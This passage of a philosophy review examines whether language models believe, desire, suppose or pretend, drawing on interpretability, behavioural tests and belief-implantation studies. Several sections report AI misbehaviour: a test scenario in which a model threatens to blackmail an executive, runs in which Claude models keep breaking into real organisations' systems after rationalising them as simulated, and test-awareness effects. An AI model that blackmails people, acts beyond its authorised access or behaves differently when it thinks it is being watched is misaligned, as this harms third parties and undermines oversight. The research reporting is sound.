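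Othello-GPT's moves depend on the information about the board in its activations. As Chalmers (2025) explains in *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence*, when researchers changed the activations for a black piece on one square to those for a white piece, the model made moves that suited the altered board. Goldstein and Levinstein argue that models also meet other conditions that philosophers have placed on representation. For example, training selects useful internal states, somewhat as evolution does. They acknowledge evidence that Othello-GPT chooses its moves using thousands of narrow rules, which may make it look less like a mind. This evidence casts doubt on how the model reasons, but it still seems to represent the board.

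However, a system can represent a board without wanting to win, and Othello-GPT learned only to make legal moves. As evidence of desires, Goldstein and Levinstein cite a 2024 study by Mei and colleagues, who had two versions of ChatGPT play the Ultimatum Game. In this game, one player proposes how to divide a sum of money, and if the other player rejects the proposal, neither gets anything. The older version tended to offer more if it had already played the responder. The newer one, based on GPT-4, didn't change its offers, but as the responder it asked for less if it had already been the proposer.

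Goldstein and Levinstein think this suggests that models can use game theory to deal with other agents. But the results also fit a wish to be fair, a wish to look fair, or a habit of writing about fairness when reminded of the other player's position. Coding agents, which use a language model to write and test software over many steps, are better evidence. They divide a task into parts and change the plan when a test fails. A natural explanation is that the agent wants the program to work and believes that a certain line is causing the failure.

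Goldstein and Levinstein think the most serious objection is that models are unstable. A small change in the wording of a prompt can change their behaviour a great deal, which makes it hard to see them as pursuing one goal by various means. They suggest two possible replies. One is that each session produces a different agent. The agent in one session might want to beat you at chess, and the agent in another might want to write you a good poem. The other reply is that all the sessions have the same underlying goal, such as pleasing the user, and that models say different things because they don't always say what they believe.

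The first reply fails if behaviour is unstable within a session, for example if rewording a request halfway through a chess game also changes what the agent seems to want. The reply also complicates the fixed-desire comparison, because two sessions would count as two subjects. An experimenter would have to give both the same goal and check that rewording requests does not change it before telling one that it is raining and asking the other to suppose that it is.

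The second reply is hard to test, since almost any answer might please somebody. If it is true, it also makes belief hard to tell apart from imagination. A model that only wants to please the user is like Ana and Ben when they both want to act out a storm. If the user proposes a game in which it is raining, the model will talk about umbrellas whether it believes it is raining or only imagines it. We could see a difference only if the user asked for something that requires getting the facts right, such as help packing for a real trip.

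Goldstein and Levinstein conclude that it is still unclear whether models have the dispositions to act that desires require. They add that a coding agent gets its goals from the user and starts each session without memory of the last. Getting its goals from the user doesn't show that the agent lacks desires, because an employee may also get her goals for the day from her manager. But she has desires of her own, such as wanting to be paid, that explain why she adopts those goals. It is unclear whether a coding agent has any comparable desire, or whether training simply makes it do what the prompt says.

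### The party in Smallville

Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini think the case for desires is stronger for language agents, which combine a language model with a memory and a procedure for making plans. Their main example is Smallville, a simulated town that Park and colleagues described in 2023. Each resident starts with a short English description of its job, relationships and goals. A program adds what the resident observes to a file called the memory stream. The language model rates each memory's importance, draws general conclusions from the memories, and writes a plan for the day, which it can revise as things happen.

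One resident's description included the goal of planning a Valentine's Day party. The agent met every other resident, invited them, and asked what they would like to do there. It then added their suggestions to the plan. It would be hard to explain what these conversations had in common without mentioning the goal.

According to Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini, an agent like this believes that P if its memory stream contains a sentence that means P, and desires that P if the stream contains "You desire that P". They argue that these sentences meet Fodor's conditions for beliefs and desires because they can be true or false, they cause behaviour, and everyday generalisations about belief and desire are largely true of them. The sentences also count as beliefs and desires under Lewis's functionalism, since the designers built the system to work as those generalisations describe. A strict psychofunctionalist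 might disagree, because a language agent's internal workings are so unlike ours.

The memory stream is a simple example of a single code with marks, since beliefs and desires are both English sentences in one file, distinguished by a few words. But "You desire that there is a party" is itself a statement in the stream, so it should also count as the agent's belief that it desires a party. It works as a desire only if the language model responds to it by planning a party. Similarly, if somebody added "Suppose that the café is closed", the sentence would be a supposition only if the model reasoned from it without sending the guests elsewhere.

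One objection concerns a novelist who gives her characters detailed beliefs and desires, then works out what each would do throughout the story. The characters seem to have states with the right roles, but surely they don't really believe or want anything. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini reply by comparing the characters to a marionette. However complicated its movements are, we explain each one by the puppeteer's thoughts about that movement. They suggest that something has beliefs and desires of its own only if we can explain its behaviour without appealing to anyone else's thoughts about that behaviour. They would also exclude companies on these grounds. If Microsoft sues Google, a lawyer files the papers because of what she believes about Microsoft's actions.

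But this reply creates a problem for the claim that Smallville's residents have beliefs. When the language model reads a resident's description and writes what the resident will do next, it acts much like the novelist. If the model has beliefs about what the resident would do, then the resident is a marionette. So stronger arguments that the model has beliefs weaken the case that the residents do.

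Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini could answer that the model is part of the agent, since they compare it to a cerebral cortex. They also doubt that a language model on its own has stable enough desires to count as an agent. The comparison is less persuasive when one language model makes the plans for a whole town, because a human cortex normally belongs to one person. The residents' desires are their own only if the model has no view about the party apart from theirs, and we can't tell from the party whether it has one.

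### Explaining outputs without attitudes

Sceptics think we can explain everything a language model does without attributing beliefs or desires to it. The model multiplies matrices to predict the next token. People who expect rain write about umbrellas, so a program that has learned to predict what they write will also write about umbrellas, even if it has no expectations about rain.

Grzankowski, Keeling and colleagues (2025) reply in *Deflating Deflationism* that the sceptic has to show two further things. The first is that the two kinds of explanation compete. We can explain why Ana picks up her umbrella in terms of neurons, but most people don't conclude that she has no desire to stay dry. A sceptic must either draw that conclusion about people too or say why models are different. Saying that a model can't reason because it only predicts the next token commits the redescription fallacy.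 Predicting the next word after "All men are mortal, Socrates is a man, therefore Socrates is" is a logic problem, and a model could learn to solve it by reasoning.

The sceptic must also show that her explanation is better. An explanation that posits fewer things is preferable only if it is as good in other ways. Citing matrix multiplication would have explained the opposite output equally well, so it doesn't help us predict what the model will output. If we instead explain a correct answer by the model's ability to keep track of what people believe, we can predict that it will pass other tests of that ability.

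Grzankowski and colleagues accept that the sceptic is probably right about some cases. A model's reports of conscious experience are weak evidence that it is conscious, because its training data contained so many similar reports. Its statements about what it wants also seem to be weak evidence, since people write a lot about their desires too. A coding agent gives better evidence of desire when its first approach to a task fails and it finds another way to finish, although the training data also contains many examples of persistence.

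Sceptics also point to surprising failures. In an old riddle, a father dies in a car crash, and the surgeon who is about to operate on his son says, "that boy is my son". The traditional answer is that the surgeon is the boy's mother. Some models gave this answer even when users changed the riddle so that the mother had died in the crash. Grzankowski and colleagues compare this to the way people say "two" when asked how many animals of each kind Moses took on the Ark, even though the Ark was Noah's. A few failures like this don't show that people can't reason, so they don't show this about models either. That seems right, but anyone who says that models have attitudes must predict some of the failures. If they can dismiss every failure as a slip, we learn no more from their explanation than from the one about matrices.

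A better alternative explanation than matrix multiplication is that the model produces what a character with certain beliefs and desires would say. This explanation also lets us predict what the model will do next, and it can explain the instability if a change of wording suggests a different character. Grzankowski and colleagues' two conditions don't rule it out as easily, because it also involves beliefs and desires but attributes them to the character rather than to the model.

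In *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models*, Chalmers says that a system has a quasi-belief that p if we can interpret its behaviour as that of something that believes p. He defines quasi-desires similarly. We can use these terms without deciding whether the system is conscious or has genuine beliefs. An interpretationist will say that quasi-beliefs are simply beliefs, but others can use the term without agreeing. For example, a coding agent can have a quasi-desire for its program to pass the tests, and we can keep that quasi-desire the same across the cases we compare. But the definition of quasi-belief doesn't settle whether a system believes something or is only pretending to, because its behaviour during a game may fit both.

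### What a represented proposition leaves open

Propositional interpretability is Chalmers's name for explaining what an AI system does in terms of its attitudes to propositions. This requires identifying both the proposition and the system's attitude to it. Knowing which concepts are active isn't enough to identify the proposition, because *kill* and *humans* could both be active whether the system represents "kill humans" or "don't kill humans". The attitude has to be identified as well, because a system can have different attitudes to the same proposition. In Chalmers's example, a system represents the proposition that Australians are unsuccessful, a stand-in for a negative judgement about a group of people. The system could believe this proposition, want it to be true, consider it probable to some degree, or merely suppose it.

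This matters if, for example, the system decides who gets a loan. If it believes that Australians are unsuccessful, it may turn them down because it doesn't expect them to repay. If it wants them to be unsuccessful, it may turn down even those who are certain to repay. If it gives the proposition a probability of 0.3, it might charge them slightly more. If it only supposes that they are unsuccessful, perhaps because a manager has asked how that would affect profits, it should treat the next Australian applicant as it did before. A probe that detected the proposition could give the same reading in all four cases.

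We can tell the cases apart only by finding out how the system uses the proposition. Theories of mental content usually appeal to the information a state carries, how the system uses it, or both. Chalmers associates probes with information and interventions with use. His long-term goal is a "thought log" that would list a system's attitudes as they arise. For a chess program, the log might show the goal of winning, a credence of 0.8 that a certain queen move will win, and then the goal of making that move. He thinks current methods work best for states like belief, and that it isn't obvious how to extend them to goals. Suppositions would also need their own entries, because a program that plans ahead has to consider many moves it never makes.

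In *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (2024), Daniel Herrmann and Benjamin Levinstein propose four standards for counting a representation in a model as belief-like. The table explains each standard and covers whether a supposition would also meet it.

| Standard | What it requires of the representation | Would a supposition meet it? |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | It is generally right about things that we expect the model to know | Not if the model often supposes things that it should know are false |
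| Coherence | It treats related propositions consistently, for example by not counting both p and not-p as true | Yes, within one supposition |
| Uniformity | It works in the same way for different subjects, such as weather and chess | Yes, if the model represents all its suppositions in the same way |
| Use | The model relies on it to produce its output | Yes, when it reasons from the supposition |

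So accuracy is the only standard that counts against a supposition, and only when the supposition is false. When Carla plans her fire drill, she supposes that it is raining but relies on true beliefs about the building and her colleagues, so most of what she represents within the supposition is accurate. A model could do equally well if researchers tested it only on suppositions that were close to the truth.

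The use standard would be more helpful if it specified the kind of use. For instance, it could require the model to rely on the representation when a user asks what is actually true, even right after a game in which something else counted as true. Goldstein and Levinstein mention a related requirement, that a model tag sentences as true or false and use the tag to decide what to say. Researchers disagree about whether anyone has found such a tag. Herrmann and Levinstein think the evidence that models have beliefs is inconclusive.

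### The problem of the bearer

Even if we knew that a belief or desire was present, we would still have to decide whose it was. In the earlier example, a model reads that it is dry in Oslo and then plays Captain Holm, who tells the user to wrap up against the snow. The belief behind this advice might belong to the trained model, to something that exists only during this conversation, or to Holm.

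The trained model is a poor candidate here because it takes part in many conversations at once, and one user may say it is dry in Oslo while another says it is pouring. If its weights store beliefs, they are lasting ones. Chalmers, like Goldstein and Levinstein, would look in a system's activations for the thoughts it has at a particular moment. So the trained model has no view about today's weather that talking about snow could contradict. It might have a lasting belief that it isn't a sailor, in which case playing Holm could still be pretence, but about who it is rather than about the weather.

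Chalmers favours a subject tied to a particular conversation. This subject has read that it is dry outside. If it keeps track of this while it plays Holm, and would drop the game and say so if the user really had to go out, it would resemble a human pretender. It would have a quasi-belief that it is dry outside and a quasi-desire to do what the user asked, which together would explain its advice about snow. This is close to Nichols and Stich's account of human pretence. Quarantine would fail if the subject continued to warn about snow when the user asked in earnest.

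If the belief belongs to Holm, the advice is sincere, because Holm believes it is snowing and wants the user to keep warm. He isn't pretending, just as Hamlet isn't pretending to be a prince. An actor who plays Hamlet is pretending, so there is pretence here only if something plays Holm as an actor plays Hamlet.

Shanahan and colleagues doubt that there is anything like an actor behind the many characters a language model can produce. They describe the model as a simulator with no beliefs or aims of its own. At any point in a conversation, several characters may fit what the model has said so far, just as several objects may fit the answers given so far in Twenty Questions. On their view, we can say that a character "believes" or "wants" something, as we do when we talk about a play. But "role play" then means something different for a model than it does for people. O'Brien argued that a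 child who pretends to be an elephant needs beliefs about the room he is in. A simulator with no beliefs isn't pretending, even if it can produce everything that Holm would say.

The answer changes again if training has made the system realise the Assistant, in Chalmers's sense, instead of playing it. The Assistant's quasi-beliefs are then the system's own, and its ordinary answers aren't pretence. When a user asks it to be Captain Holm, the Assistant plays him while quasi-believing that the weather is dry. If the prompt somehow made the system realise Holm as well, either the system would have changed its mind about the weather or a different subject would have taken over.

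An experimenter who wants to compare believing with pretending therefore has to keep the bearer fixed as well as the desires. Suppose she tells a chatbot in one session that it is raining, and in another asks it to pretend that it is. The second request might bring out a more playful character who wants to amuse the user. That character's desires could then account for any difference in the answers, even if believing and pretending did not differ. She could reduce this risk by giving the same Assistant the same practical task in both sessions, and by asking it what the weather is really like during and after the pretence.

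## Behavioural experiments on language models

The attitudes a language model attributes to other people are the easiest to test, because the right answer doesn't depend on what the model itself believes or wants. If a text says that Ana believes it is raining, the model should answer that she believes it, even if it has also been told that the weather is dry. Testing how a model reasons from a false premise is harder, and testing whether it has come to believe the premise is harder still.

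### Asserting a sentence and reading it aloud

In 1942 the philosopher G. E. Moore drew attention to sentences like "It is raining, but I don't believe that it is." Both halves can be true, since it can rain without the speaker knowing, but it would be absurd to say this. The usual explanation is that someone who asserts that it is raining presents herself as believing it, and then says that she doesn't. She can read the sentence aloud without absurdity, because readers don't have to believe what they read. It can also be supposed without absurdity. Carla could suppose that it is raining and that she doesn't believe it, and conclude that she would go out without an umbrella and get wet.

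Moore's paradox can therefore be used to test whether a model distinguishes words that express a speaker's belief from words that don't. In *Assertion and Belief*, Zheng, Cao and colleagues (2026) ran this test on 11 open-weight models and Claude Haiku 5.5, each with and without written reasoning before its answer. They made three sentences from each of 200 simple propositions, such as "The side gate is closed": a Moorean sentence that added "but I don't believe that", a coherent one that added "but that's okay", and a contradiction that added "but it isn't". They told the model that someone called Robin had sincerely said one of these sentences and asked whether it made sense. Overall, the models accepted the coherent sentence most often, the Moorean sentence less often and the contradiction least often, which is the same order in which people rank them.

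When Zheng and colleagues reworded the second half of the sentence, or put other material between the halves, no family of models accepted the new versions more often than the original. This suggests that the models had not simply learned to reject sentences of that form. Zheng and colleagues then kept the original sentence and changed what Robin was doing. In the new story, a teacher asks each student to read out the line on a worksheet and add a comment. Robin's line is "The side gate is closed", and her comment is that she doesn't believe it. The table shows how much the classroom story raised the share of "yes" answers, in percentage points.

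| What Robin says | With reasoning | Without reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| The Moorean sentence, with the first half on her worksheet | +53 | +40 |
| The coherent sentence | +6 | +15 |
| "It's my turn, but I don't believe that", which is not on her worksheet | −4 | +10 |

The last row is a better control than the coherent sentence, which had less room to improve because the models already accepted it more often. Robin is asserting "It's my turn", not reading it from anything, so the sentence should still be odd in a classroom. With reasoning, the models still judged it odd. Without reasoning, the classroom setting made them somewhat more lenient about everything, so perhaps 25 to 30 of the 40 points are due to the reading itself.

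### Speakers and listeners that don't match

A language model could reach these judgements by inferring what Robin must believe, or from having learned that such sentences are odd unless somebody is reading them. To distinguish these possibilities, Zheng and colleagues used the Rational Speech Act framework, a mathematical model of conversation. It describes a speaker who chooses what to say in a given state, and a listener who infers that state from what she says. Here the state includes the facts, Robin's evidence, what she believes, and whether she is asserting or reading.

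Let A(s, u) be 1 if the norms of what Robin is doing permit her to say u in state s, and 0 if they don't. Let N(u) be the number of states in which u is literally true. The probability that she says u is then

S(u | s) ∝ A(s, u) / N(u),

where ∝ means "is proportional to". Dividing by N(u) makes her prefer sentences that are true in few states, since they tell the listener more. For example, suppose that Robin is reading aloud and may say either "The gate is closed", which is true in three of the states, or the Moorean sentence, which is true in two. The weights are 1/3 and 1/2, so the probabilities are 0.4 and 0.6. The listener then combines S with P(s), the probability of each state before Robin speaks:

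L(s | u) ∝ P(s) × S(u | s).

So if Robin would never say u in state s, a listener who hears u must rule out s, however likely s was beforehand. Zheng and colleagues checked whether the models followed this rule.

Zheng and colleagues asked the models to rate what Robin would say in each of 12 states. In one, she has seen inspection results showing that a glass skywalk is safe, but it looks dangerous and she believes that it isn't safe. If people may assert whatever their evidence justifies, she can say the Moorean sentence "The skywalk is safe, but I don't believe it is." If they may assert only what they believe (the belief norm), she can't say this, though she can say that the skywalk is unsafe. The Qwen and Gemma models and Haiku mostly followed the belief norm, and nearly all of them ruled out the Moorean sentence in the skywalk case.

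The researchers then asked the same models which state Robin might be in if she did say the Moorean sentence. Many included the skywalk, although they had just ruled out her saying it there. Without reasoning, the average share of ruled-out states that models now accepted ranged from 2% to 34% across model families. With reasoning, these averages rose to between 27% and 58%. Only four of the 24 combinations of model and reasoning setting gave consistent answers for every state.

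Based on 1,741 passages of the models' reasoning, Zheng and colleagues suggest that the models judge the sentence by recalling a rule. They conclude that the models don't reason about a speaker. When the sentence came without a context, the models rejected it in 70% of the passages by naming Moore's paradox or stating that sincere assertion implies belief. When the context made the sentence acceptable, the models usually reinterpreted it, for instance by treating the first half as a report of what was in some notes. No passage contained an inference from Robin's evidence and beliefs to what she was entitled to assert. In the skywalk case, Haiku cited the rule every time and rejected the sentence because of it about half the time.

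The mismatch is good evidence that a model's answers as speaker and as listener don't come from one consistent picture of Robin. The evidence that the model recalls a rule is weaker because, as Zheng and colleagues acknowledge, what a model writes before answering may not be what produces the answer. A consistent picture could still produce some of the mismatches, since a listener who learns that Robin has said something odd has to explain it, and the skywalk is a sensible explanation even for someone who would have said something different in her place. It would help to know whether people's answers as speakers and listeners match, but the study compares models with people only on the basic judgements.

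### Confusing what someone believes with what is true

A model could not have learned from its training whether Robin's gate was closed. Attributing a belief may be harder when the model has its own information about the subject. *Belief in the Machine* (2024) presents a set of tests called KaBLE, which covers facts, the user's beliefs, other people's beliefs, and knowledge about knowledge. In one task, the user writes "I believe that X" and asks "Do I believe that X?" The correct answer is "yes" whether or not X is true. In 2025 Suzgun and colleagues found that even capable models answered "no" more often when X was false.

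In *Whether LLMs Can Navigate Beliefs and Facts Depends on How You Phrase It*, Nguyen and Salim (2026) gave this task to ten open-weight models, using 500 true statements, 500 false ones and 18 ways of expressing a belief. With "I believe", accuracy was 28 percentage points lower for false statements than for true ones. The gap was 49 points with "I am certain" and 50 with "I vaguely remember". With "I seriously doubt", accuracy was 14 points higher for false statements.

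The reversal suggests that the model may be answering "Is X true?" instead of the question about the user's attitude. If so, when a user believes something false, it will tend to say they don't believe it. When a user doubts something true, it will tend to say they don't doubt it, because the fact seems to contradict the doubt. Nguyen and Salim found that 43% of the reasoning passages they sampled mainly checked whether the statement was true. On false statements, those passages led to the right answer 25% of the time, compared with 76% for the rest.

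That could be a coincidence if some questions both invite fact-checking and are hard, so Nguyen and Salim also varied the instructions. Across "believe", "think", "suppose" and "am certain", accuracy on false statements was 48%. It rose to 81% when they told the models not to check the facts, and fell to 37% when they told the models to check them. The models can therefore usually tell what a user believes, but often answer a different question. Nguyen and Salim also reduced the attention that models paid to the statement while answering. In Llama 3.1 8B, this raised accuracy on users' false beliefs from 59% to 71%, and the model remained nearly as good at recognising that the statements were false. The effects on the other models were small or mixed.

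Some of the "errors" may be reasonable. On a strict reading, one can only remember what is the case, so nobody can remember, even vaguely, that Paris is in Italy. A model might then be right to deny that the user remembers it. This doesn't explain the result for "I am certain", which had nearly the same gap, because people can be certain of something false. Models do seem more likely to correct users who say they are certain. For the five largest models, accuracy on false statements was at least 73% when users said they were 0% to 80% confident, but it dropped by 18 to 48 points when they said they were 100% confident.

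In these cases, what the model takes to be true interferes with its account of someone else's beliefs. In a failure of quarantine, the model would instead come to take as true a claim it had only supposed or attributed to someone else.

### Reasoning from a false premise

A language model told to suppose that the Eiffel Tower is in Rome, and asked what language the ticket seller would speak, should answer Italian. To do so, it has to set aside one thing it learned in training, that the tower is in Paris, and use another, that people in Rome speak Italian. In Nichols and Stich's theory, the UpDater does this for human pretenders by removing the beliefs that conflict with the premise.

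Models often seem to set aside too little of their stored knowledge when reasoning from a counterfactual premise. Yamin, Ghosal and Wilder (2025), in *Can LLMs Reconcile Knowledge Conflicts in Counterfactual Reasoning?*, gave models multi-step problems that required combining such a premise with stored knowledge. The models generally struggled, and often answered from stored knowledge alone. *Flying Pigs, FaR and Beyond* (2025) suggests that two processes compete, automatic retrieval of facts and more controlled reasoning from the stated premises. This is a hypothesis about the mechanism, and the same errors would occur if a model misread the question. *Reasoning Model is Stubborn* (2025) describes something close to misreading, in which models trained to reason at length sometimes treat an unexpected condition in a question as a typo or translation mistake and ignore it.

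All three studies date from 2025, and newer models may do better. But we can only test quarantine in a model that accepts the premise and answers "Italian", because a model that refuses the premise has no supposition to keep separate. If the model then books a hotel in Rome for a user who really wants to see the tower, quarantine has failed. We would also need to make the same request without the supposition to see how often models get it wrong anyway.

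Geng, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Accumulating Context Changes the Beliefs of Language Models*, tested something similar, but with moral dilemmas and requests that raise safety concerns. They asked a model for its view, had it debate another model over several rounds, and asked again. Each model had to take a side and try to convince the other. GPT-5 changed its stated view in 54.7% of cases and its choice of action in a related task in 40.6%. The figures for Claude 4 Sonnet were 24.9% and 40.0%.

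Arguing for an assigned position is a little like playing a part, so these changes might be leaks. But the models also read their opponent's arguments, and beliefs are supposed to respond to arguments. Reading alone had a smaller effect. After reading texts on political subjects, GPT-5 changed 13.5% of its stated positions and Grok 4 changed 27.2%. To separate leaks from persuasion, researchers could have one model write a one-sided speech as an exercise, then give the speech to another model as somebody's sincere opinion. If the first model's views moved as much as the second's, the first model's change would be hard to describe as persuasion by evidence.

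Leaks are easier to find when the falsehood comes from training, because training changes the weights and so affects every later conversation. Yamin and colleagues found that training models to reason from counterfactual premises often damaged the knowledge they already had. Developers sometimes train a model to give false answers on a subject so that it will "unlearn" the true ones. According to *On the Hidden Costs of Counterfactual Knowledge Training in LLM Unlearning* (2026), this makes the model give more false answers on unrelated subjects as well. A child who pretends that a banana is a telephone doesn't start misnaming other fruit, but she knows that she is pretending, whereas the models had no comparable sign that the false answers were only an exercise.

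### Scenarios taken as real or as tests

A model working as an agent may act differently depending on whether it believes its situation is real or a test. In 2025 Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, published experiments on what it called agentic misalignment. *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?* (2026), a study of how people react to such reports, reproduces an account of one scenario, in which a model reads emails, learns that an executive is having an affair, and threatens to tell his wife and superiors. Anthropic also compared runs in which the model said it thought the scenario was real with runs in which it said the scenario was a test.

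This comparison of one task under two attitudes isn't a controlled experiment, because what the model wrote determined which group each run went into. In some runs it may have reasoned more carefully, which could have led it both to notice signs of a test and to reject blackmail. Blackmail would then be rarer in the "test" runs even if thinking that it was a test had no effect. The model's statement might also be part of a justification for something it was going to do anyway.

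A model that suspects a test may differ from one that doesn't in its desires as well as its beliefs, because it may want to make a good impression on whoever is watching. Telling a randomly chosen half of the models that the scenario is a test would solve only part of this problem, since it would also give them a hint about how the experimenter wanted them to behave.

A later episode shows models acting on a false belief about their situation. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes Anthropic's July 2026 review of 141,006 security test runs, in six of which a Claude model had gained unauthorised access to real organisations' systems. The models' task was to break into a fictional target, and Anthropic had told them in the prompt that they were in a simulation with no internet access. They could in fact reach the internet because of a misunderstanding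 between Anthropic and an outside partner.

According to Anthropic, the models mistook the real systems for parts of the simulation during most of each run. The table shows what happened when there were signs that the targets were real.

| Model | What it concluded | What it did |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 (four runs) | Eventually recognised that the target was real | Continued in all four |
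| Claude Mythos 5 (one run) | Considered that it might be on the real internet, then decided that it was in a simulation | Continued |
| An internal research model (one run) | Decided late in the run that its target was real | Stopped |

The models were mistaken about their situation rather than pretending, like someone who attacks a building thinking that a training exercise is still under way. So the incidents don't show that a pretence leaked into what the models believed, but they do show how much a model's actions can depend on whether it believes its situation is real. Mythos 5 reasoned that its action would be "NOT okay" on the real internet, and went ahead only after persuading itself that it wasn't on the real internet. One of its reasons was that the systems gave the year as 2026, which it took as a sign that they were staged. It may have reached this conclusion more easily because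 the conclusion allowed it to continue the task, somewhat as heavy coffee drinkers found it easier to doubt that caffeine was bad for them.

The research model behaved more like Van Leeuwen, who stopped fighting monsters when he realised that his friend was really stuck in the mud. Its run also comes closest here to a fixed-desire comparison, because the model and the task stayed the same while its view of the target changed. But the model decided that the target was real when it discovered that the target had nothing to do with the challenge. Attacking the target would then no longer have helped with the task, so the model had a reason to stop even if it didn't mind harming real organisations.

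It is also unclear why Opus 4.7 carried on. In two of its runs, it reasoned that the real company must be part of the exercise. Anthropic's analysis gives this explanation for every run in which a model recognised a real system and continued, but its description of the four runs mentions the reasoning only in those two. All this evidence comes from what the models wrote as they worked. Anthropic also cautions that the incidents were not a controlled comparison and that it would need more tests to conclude that newer models behave better.

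### Implanting a false fact

Researchers would have more control if they could decide what a model believed before giving it a task. In *Believe It or Not*, Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) tried this with 24 false facts, such as that cakes bake best at 450°F (the usual temperature is 350°F). For each fact, they wrote several paragraphs describing a world in which it was true, then used three methods to try to make a model believe it.

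The simplest method was a prompt. The researchers had Claude write 20 prompts that presented the fact as convincingly as possible, and used the one that worked best. In the second, they edited the model's weights directly to replace individual statements. In the third, called synthetic document finetuning, a language model wrote 40,000 documents that took the fact for granted, including news articles, academic papers and textbook passages. The researchers then trained the target model on these documents and 40,000 ordinary web pages. Without the ordinary pages, the model tended to bring up the fact when nobody had asked about it. Most of the experiments used Llama 3.3 70B.

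They chose facts that differed in how much they conflicted with what the model already knew.

| Kind of false fact | Example |
|---|---|
| An event after the model's training data ends | Indonesia withdrew its application to join BRICS in January 2025 |
| An event before the data ends | The golfer Dustin Johnson turned down a move to the LIV tour in 2022 |
| A subtle technical falsehood | Roman concrete heals itself by absorbing methane from the air |
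| A blatant falsehood | Gravity follows an inverse cube law |

Slocum and colleagues tested whether a model would use the false fact by giving it tasks that depended on the fact without mentioning it. For the cake example, they asked it to write code for a smart oven, explain safety rules in commercial kitchens, and estimate how much bakeries spend on maintaining their equipment. Prompting and training on documents usually led models to rely on the false fact, but editing the weights did not.

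The two successful methods produced different results when the researchers challenged the fact. They told the models that they had learned something false and should answer from first principles. They also asked the models to find the errors in a text that contained the fact, and had another model argue against it for four turns. The prompted models often gave up the fact, while the models trained on documents mostly kept it and sometimes tried to persuade the opposing model. In another test on six facts, giving a trained Qwen model more time to reason made hardly any difference.

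Blatant falsehoods were the exception. A model trained on documents about the inverse cube law used it to solve physics problems, but identified it as false when asked to criticise a text that stated it. People treat suppositions in roughly this way, reasoning from them in some contexts and denying them in others. But people also fail to connect things they believe, and a student might apply a formula in homework that she would reject if she stopped to think about it.

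The comparison between prompting and training on documents comes closest, of the designs discussed here, to holding desires fixed. The models start out identical, and the false fact and the tasks are the same. As with Ana and Ben, the difference shows only in some situations. The prompted and trained models act alike on ordinary tasks but differ when they have to say what is really true.

The experiment does not establish that the prompted model only supposes the fact. Writing code that sets an oven to 450°F is more like taking an umbrella than drumming on a desk, since a user could burn a cake. The model might hold a weak belief, like someone who accepts a surprising claim but drops it at the first objection. Or it might be following instructions, first from the prompt and then from the person who told it to think again. The researchers did not ask the model merely to suppose that cakes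 bake at 450°F before a user asked for the code. Doing so would show whether the model kept the supposition out of a practical task.

Whether a model mentions where a claim came from may help decide between these explanations. In *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?*, Sutradhar and Roger (2026) put false facts in a marked part of the prompt and asked questions that depended on them. When an ordinary Qwen model with 8 billion parameters answered in line with a false fact, it nearly always cited the prompt as the source. This suggests that it treated the fact as a given for the conversation rather than as something it had learned, though people also cite sources for things they believe.

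To get a model to accept any fact in that part of the prompt, Sutradhar and Roger trained it on documents about thousands of false facts, placing the relevant fact before each document. They then tested it on facts it had never seen. They define the belief rate as the share of answers that act on the fact without naming the prompt as its source. On simple questions, the rate was 9% before training, 65% after training on 100 facts and 86% after 10,000. Training therefore changed the effect of the same words in the same place, although the model still abandoned facts under pressure more easily than one trained on documents about a single fact.

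A further round of training, which rewarded the model for not mentioning the prompt, raised the belief rate again. Sutradhar and Roger point out that this rewards the behaviour they were measuring, so a higher score may only mean that the model has learned to leave out its source. A model could do this without believing what it says, just as an actor doesn't mention the script while performing.

They also found that models they had trained on documents about a single false fact became worse at telling real things from fictional ones, such as Hogwarts or a river the researchers had invented. This complicates the comparison between prompting and training, because a trained model can differ from a prompted one in more than a single belief. It may defend the false fact partly because it has become more likely to defend falsehoods in general.

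The same tests are even harder to interpret when a model is playing a character. *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* applied them to models playing historical characters, using claims that people of the time would have accepted, for example that light travels through a substance called the ether. The researchers had the model make the claim, then told it that many experts disagreed. A version of Llama 3.3 trained on 300 in-character answers stood by such claims 14.2% of the time and relied on them in later reasoning 34.5% of the time. With more thorough character training, the figures were 62.3% and 70.1%.

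The second version may have come closer to believing in the ether, or it may only have been better at staying in character. The instruction to play the character was still in the prompt during the tests, and a good actor playing a Victorian physicist would defend the ether too. A more informative test would remove that instruction, or give the model a practical problem whose solution depends on whether the ether exists.

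## Reading truth and fiction from a model's internal states

A model playing a Victorian physicist could defend the ether whether or not it believes the ether exists. Researchers have therefore looked inside the model for a difference between the two cases, often with a truth probe, which learns to separate true statements from false ones using only the activations those statements produce.

### How to train a truth probe

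Imagine a model with only two activations at each token, instead of the thousands in a real model. We give it two true statements and two false ones, and record both activations at the full stop ending each statement.

| Statement | Our label | Activations |
|---|---|---|
| Riga is in Latvia. | True | (5, 1) |
| Surat is in India. | True | (3, 3) |
| Riga is in Peru. | False | (1, 2) |
| Surat is in Chad. | False | (1, 4) |

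The true statements average (4, 2) and the false ones (1, 3). Subtracting the second average from the first gives (3, −1), which is the truth direction. To score a statement, we multiply its first number by 3 and subtract its second number. The true statements score 14 and 6, and the false ones 1 and −1. The point halfway between the two averages scores 5, so we classify anything above 5 as true. A new statement with the activations (4, 3) scores 9, so we classify it as true. Many probes use logistic regression, which chooses the direction differently but also classifies statements by comparing a weighted sum to a threshold.

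We supply the labels, and the probe will use anything in the activations that matches them, which may not be truth. True statements also tend to be more plausible and more familiar than false ones. In *Epistemic Familiarity is Associated With Belief Stability in Large Language Models*, Dies, Maynard and colleagues (2025) estimated familiarity from the probabilities that models gave to the words completing each statement. On average, true statements were the most familiar, followed by false ones, statements from fiction, and statements about things the researchers had made up. A truth direction might also track what the model is about to say. Developers train chatbots to answer truthfully, so in ordinary conversation the true answer is usually also the one the model should give.

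To find out which of these a direction tracks, we need cases where they differ, just as Ana and Ben had to want to stay dry before they behaved differently.

### Events that could and couldn't happen

Lepori, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Is This Just Fantasy?*, looked for directions in a model's activations that track plausibility. They used sets of sentences that differ in a word or two. For example, chilling a drink with ice is probable, with snow improbable, and with fire impossible. They call chilling a drink with yesterday inconceivable, because the words don't describe an event. For each pair of categories, they took matched sentences, one from each category, subtracted the activations at one sentence's full stop from those at the other's, and averaged the differences over many sentence pairs.

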